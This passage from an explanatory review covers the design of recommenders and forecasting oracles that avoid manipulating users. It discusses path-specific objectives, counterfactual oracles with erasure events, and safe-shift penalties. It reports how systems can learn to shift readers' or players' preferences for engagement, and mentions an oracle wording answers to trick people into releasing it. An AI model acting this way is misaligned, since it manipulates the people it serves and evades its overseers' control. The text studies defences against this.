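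A myopic recommender would also start with cats. But a recommender with a path-specific objective can give up a click today to earn a reader's loyalty, if the designers classed loyalty as robust.

### Defaults, and a test in the simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to specify how the delicate state changes over time. The most principled is to simulate how it would evolve under a policy the designers trust. If they cannot simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how preferences tend to change by themselves, or hold preferences at their present values. The specified changes must not depend on the action being judged, because that would restore the incentive.

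They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news service, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalties as robust. Population-based training (PBT) normally compares recommenders by how well they do with readers in their current state, but here it compared them by how well they would have done if readers' interests had followed the default course. The trusted policy picked articles at random.

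In runs of 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests, and the simulated policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalties changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Interests still drifted, as they do in this simulation even under random recommendations. Context swapping seemed to work at first, while it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

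The experiment shows that changing the score used for selection can weaken the incentive that PBT reveals. The test conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers could observe every reader's interests directly and knew the rule by which those interests changed.

Farquhar and colleagues also interpret several earlier methods as path-specific objectives with different defaults. With context swapping, the default is what other learners did in a parallel copy of the environment. This default is imperfect because the copies drift apart. Decoupled approval takes its default from a separate draw from the learner's own policy. Other researchers have proposed freezing a model of the user's preferences and scoring the system by that model, which in effect holds the delicate state fixed. All of these methods therefore make a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, a requirement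 their inventors had not acknowledged.

### The case that no experiment supplies

To use a path-specific objective on real people, designers need a correct causal diagram and some way to observe preferences. They also have to decide which parts of the state are delicate and predict what would happen if an action had all its usual effects except those on the delicate parts.

In the panda example, they need to know how someone who clicked on one panda post would respond to another if the first had not changed their interest. No such reader exists, so even thorough randomisation of posts will only produce data on readers who clicked on pandas and changed, or who saw cats and did not. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if some variable passes on the action's influence both along a path that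 should count and along one that should not. Here that variable is the first click, which keeps the reader on the site and also changes their interest.

Designers can fill the gap with an assumption. The table's figure of 0.4 × 0.4 assumes that an unchanged reader would respond to a second panda post exactly as to the first. Carey and colleagues suggested learning people's responses from data in which each user saw only one post. The commenter who invented the panda example replied that this would leave much less data to learn from, and perhaps make the recommendations much worse.

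Armstrong and Gorman show how a wrong assumption can bring the manipulation back. In their example, based on a patent, an AI system in a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and tries to increase their spending. A newcomer who loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon may overrate that weapon and buy it. To prevent this, the designers treat the newcomer's ranking of weapons as delicate and have the system predict purchases from the original ranking.

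Now suppose that the opponent can carry either a longsword or an equally effective but more expensive mace. Watching an opponent also teaches the newcomer how to use that opponent's weapon. The system then only ever observes two combinations:

| Opponent carries | Newcomer's ranking | Newcomer learns to use | Newcomer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Unchanged | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Now favours the mace | Mace | Mace |

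To score the opponent with the mace, the system has to predict what a newcomer with an unchanged ranking and some skill with a mace would buy. If it has learned that rankings determine purchases, it predicts the longsword and gains nothing by choosing that opponent. But the data are equally consistent with skills determining purchases. A system that has learned this predicts the mace and keeps choosing the opponent who carries one. As before, this systematically shifts newcomers' rankings, even though the diagram admits no incentive to shift them.

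More data might include the missing combination, but perhaps only from unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did.

In the discussion, one of the researchers behind the incentive concept agreed that a system can influence a variable as a side effect without having an incentive to control it. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name partly to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The commenter who brought up pandas proposed treating the newcomer's skills as delicate too, but conceded that each additional delicate variable leaves the system less able to do its job.

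The objection applies more to the system's model of people than to the objective. If rankings determine purchases, a system that modelled this correctly would leave newcomers' rankings alone. But designers cannot determine by ordinary experiment which model their system has learned, so they cannot rely on the objective without some other check on how the system affects people.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

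With forecasts, designers can create the missing case by withholding the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. They were worried about a very capable oracle that words its answers so as to trick people into releasing it, but their design also deals with ordinary self-fulfilling forecasts. It works as follows:

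1. The oracle gives a forecast o of some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure event* E occurs. Nobody sees the forecast, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast against it.
3. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives a reward of zero and the episode ends. Only then do people read the forecast.

If S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 when an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward is I × S(F, o). Its expected value is

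P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

If nobody reads the forecast, it cannot affect F, so the assumption behind proper scoring rules holds again. The best forecast is E[F | E], the expected value of F when the forecast goes unread. Everitt and colleagues list this design, which its inventors call a counterfactual oracle, among the methods that remove an instrumental control incentive.

Suppose that 30 percent of concerts sell out when the newspaper publishes no forecast. A forecaster trained in this way would predict 0.3, and its training would not reward exaggeration. But with the response assumed earlier, publishing a forecast of 0.3 raises the true probability to 0.45, so the forecast still influences readers and is too low once published.

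Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could read a forecast, the company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

after a forecast of 6. As training went on, the error on erased forecasts fell to zero, while the error on published ones did not. A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but erased episodes contain nothing that would lead the network to it.

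Whether the gap matters depends on what the forecast is for. A road authority that asks how many accidents a junction will have if nobody intervenes wants this answer because it hopes to prevent those accidents. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about questions on future risks, where a good prediction should be self-negating. But someone deciding how early to buy a concert ticket needs the probability that holds after everyone has read the newspaper.

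The design also needs many questions, because the oracle learns only from erased episodes. If one forecast in a hundred is erased, 100,000 questions produce 1,000 training examples, and people get no answer to those 1,000 questions. Somebody also has to bring about the outcome in the erased cases. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors must give the treatment without seeing the forecast. After an erasure, people must also not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

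*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Users still receive every answer, but the forecast is only as good as the model's description of a world without that forecast. Path-specific objectives face the same kind of difficulty.

Erasing a forecast does not undo the effects of earlier ones. Suppose a newspaper's published forecasts gradually make one concert hall sell out every time. Its later concerts are then easier to predict, including those for which the forecast is erased. The reward for a single forecast does not include this benefit. But if the newspaper ran several forecasters in different cities and kept the one with the best record on erased forecasts, it could select for forecasters that make concerts easier to predict in this way.

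### Penalising departures from safe shifts

A recommender cannot learn from erased recommendations, because users cannot click on articles they never see. In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues instead add a penalty to the recommender's objective. They list a few preference changes that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalise the recommender for departing from them, without trying to define which changes are harmful.

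One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur under random recommendations, called the natural preference shift. The ideal baseline would be how preferences would develop if people could see and consider everything on offer, but nobody can collect such data. Random recommendations at least remove the recommender's control.

At each step, the penalised objective adds up three valuations of the item that the user chose:

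value to current preferences + ν₁ × value to initial preferences + ν₂ × value to preferences under random recommendations

The numbers ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and the experiments gave all three valuations equal weight. Suppose a user who has become a conspiracy theorist chooses a conspiracy video. The video is worth 1 to them now, but it would have been worth −1 at the start and −0.5 after a period of random recommendations, so its total score is −0.5. A gardening video worth 0.4 under all three valuations scores 1.2, so the recommender scores higher by offering it, even though the user now prefers the conspiracy video.

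Carroll and colleagues trained four recommenders on simulated users, with these results:

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

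The sum rises sharply for the long-term recommender, as expected, since the penalised version was trained to maximise it. The change in what users chose is more informative. Judged by users' initial preferences, the value of the chosen items rose from zero without the penalty to 6.21 with it.

With the penalty, engagement fell by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably consider it large. The loss was 14 percent for recommenders trained inside the learned model of users. The myopic recommender's engagement rose with the penalty. Carroll and colleagues attribute that recommender's behaviour to greedy pursuit of the new objective and describe it as somewhat arbitrary, so the rise may be only weak evidence that a penalty can be added without losing engagement.

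With a penalty, unlike a path-specific objective, engagement from changed preferences still counts, so the recommender has an incentive to change people's preferences whenever the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. Like other penalties on change, this one can also create an incentive to keep preferences as they are. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system optimised only for value as judged by people's initial preferences would actively try to keep those preferences from changing.

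Random recommendations are not neutral either. They reflect whatever content the company has available, so on a site full of outrage the "natural" shift in preferences would be towards outrage. In the simulation, users' preferences also drifted under random recommendations, but in the opposite direction to the one trained recommenders pushed them. The method is also cautious by design, and because no list of safe shifts will be complete, it penalises some changes that would have been good for people.

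### Which changes in preferences are legitimate

Choosing a default or a safe shift means deciding which version of a person a system should serve. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. To find out whether any general rule settles such cases, they compared eight objectives:

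| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still change people |
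| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if preferences evolve as they would without the system | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, with no regard for later | Rewards clickbait |
| Privileged | The version that the designers consider right | Designers have to pick that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

They place path-specific objectives and their own earlier penalty under the "natural shifts" objective. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that this objective can still change people for the worse. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that scores its actions by the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant will urge him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates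 the life and rates every further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because he would have approved if he had never become a poet. The assistant had no incentive to change his preferences, but they changed because it helped him do what he wanted.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. The letters stand for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that a policy π be at least as good as inaction by the standards of every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have:

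EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

The system may use a passing policy if no other passing policy does better for one θ without doing worse for another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. But in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the original Bob objects to any exposure, so the system must leave him alone.

That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the conspiracy theories were instead classical music, which Bob dislikes until he has heard enough of it, many people would call the exposure education, but ParetoUD would still forbid it. Knowing how much each version of a person likes each outcome is therefore not enough to tell manipulation from teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that do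 very little or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements differ from one occasion to another. It argues that AI systems should follow legitimate changes and may ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. Reweighting someone's answers may be appropriate if they have thought a question through and reached a firmer view, but a training method that tolerates noise is more suitable if their answers merely fluctuate. A system that treats all change as noise would ignore people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

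Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have preferences independent of influence that a system could respect. They review evidence that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, the people they spend time with and the questions they are asked. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If this is right, the "natural" course of preferences under a default action is just the result of other influences, and asking users whether they approve of a change may affect their answer.

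Kanwal and Tran also note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, often with general approval. They propose judging the whole course of a person's preferences by whether it is coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation and empowering. These criteria would distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from classical music better than the numbers do. But they can conflict, as when good information undermines a commitment someone endorses. A designer would also still have to turn them into something a system can measure.

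Refusing to follow any change has a cost as well, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, try to model. Each person in their model has values V and an assistant with an estimate M of those values. Circumstances favour certain values, E, which move over time. In a version with a single value, and without social influence or random exploration, each step changes V and M as follows:

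V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M ← M + λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast people learn from experience, α how strongly the assistant pulls them towards its estimate, and λ how fast it updates that estimate. If E moves by v at every step, V and M eventually move at the same speed, with V trailing E by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant trails by 0.1. A strong assistant that updates slowly, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, increases this gap to 0.5. If the same assistant updates ten times as fast, the gap is 0.14. The person may not notice this, because even the slow assistant's estimate is only 0.2 away from their own values. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more the better it matches their present values. They call the result a trust trap, in which a person and an assistant agree while both lose touch with their surroundings.

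This assistant maximises nothing, so the lock-in can occur without any incentive. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI agents might also acquire hidden incentives to make users more predictable, citing the 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues. They argue for assistants that adapt, and draw on philosophy for support. L. A. Paul holds that some experiences transform what a person values, and an assistant that anchors people to their present values might keep them from having such experiences. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. However, his theory concerns a person's own choices, and a recommender that used it could raise its score by making the user's future values easier to satisfy.

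The model also assumes that some values suit a person's circumstances and that people move towards those values by learning. It therefore leaves out the hard cases, where nobody agrees on how a person's values should change. Its remedy, faster updating, tracks every change in V, whatever caused it. If an assistant had talked Bob into believing conspiracy theories, it would quickly update its estimate of V and serve his new values. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about periodically retraining a reward model. By the time the company asks Bob again what he wants, he may ask for more conspiracy theories.
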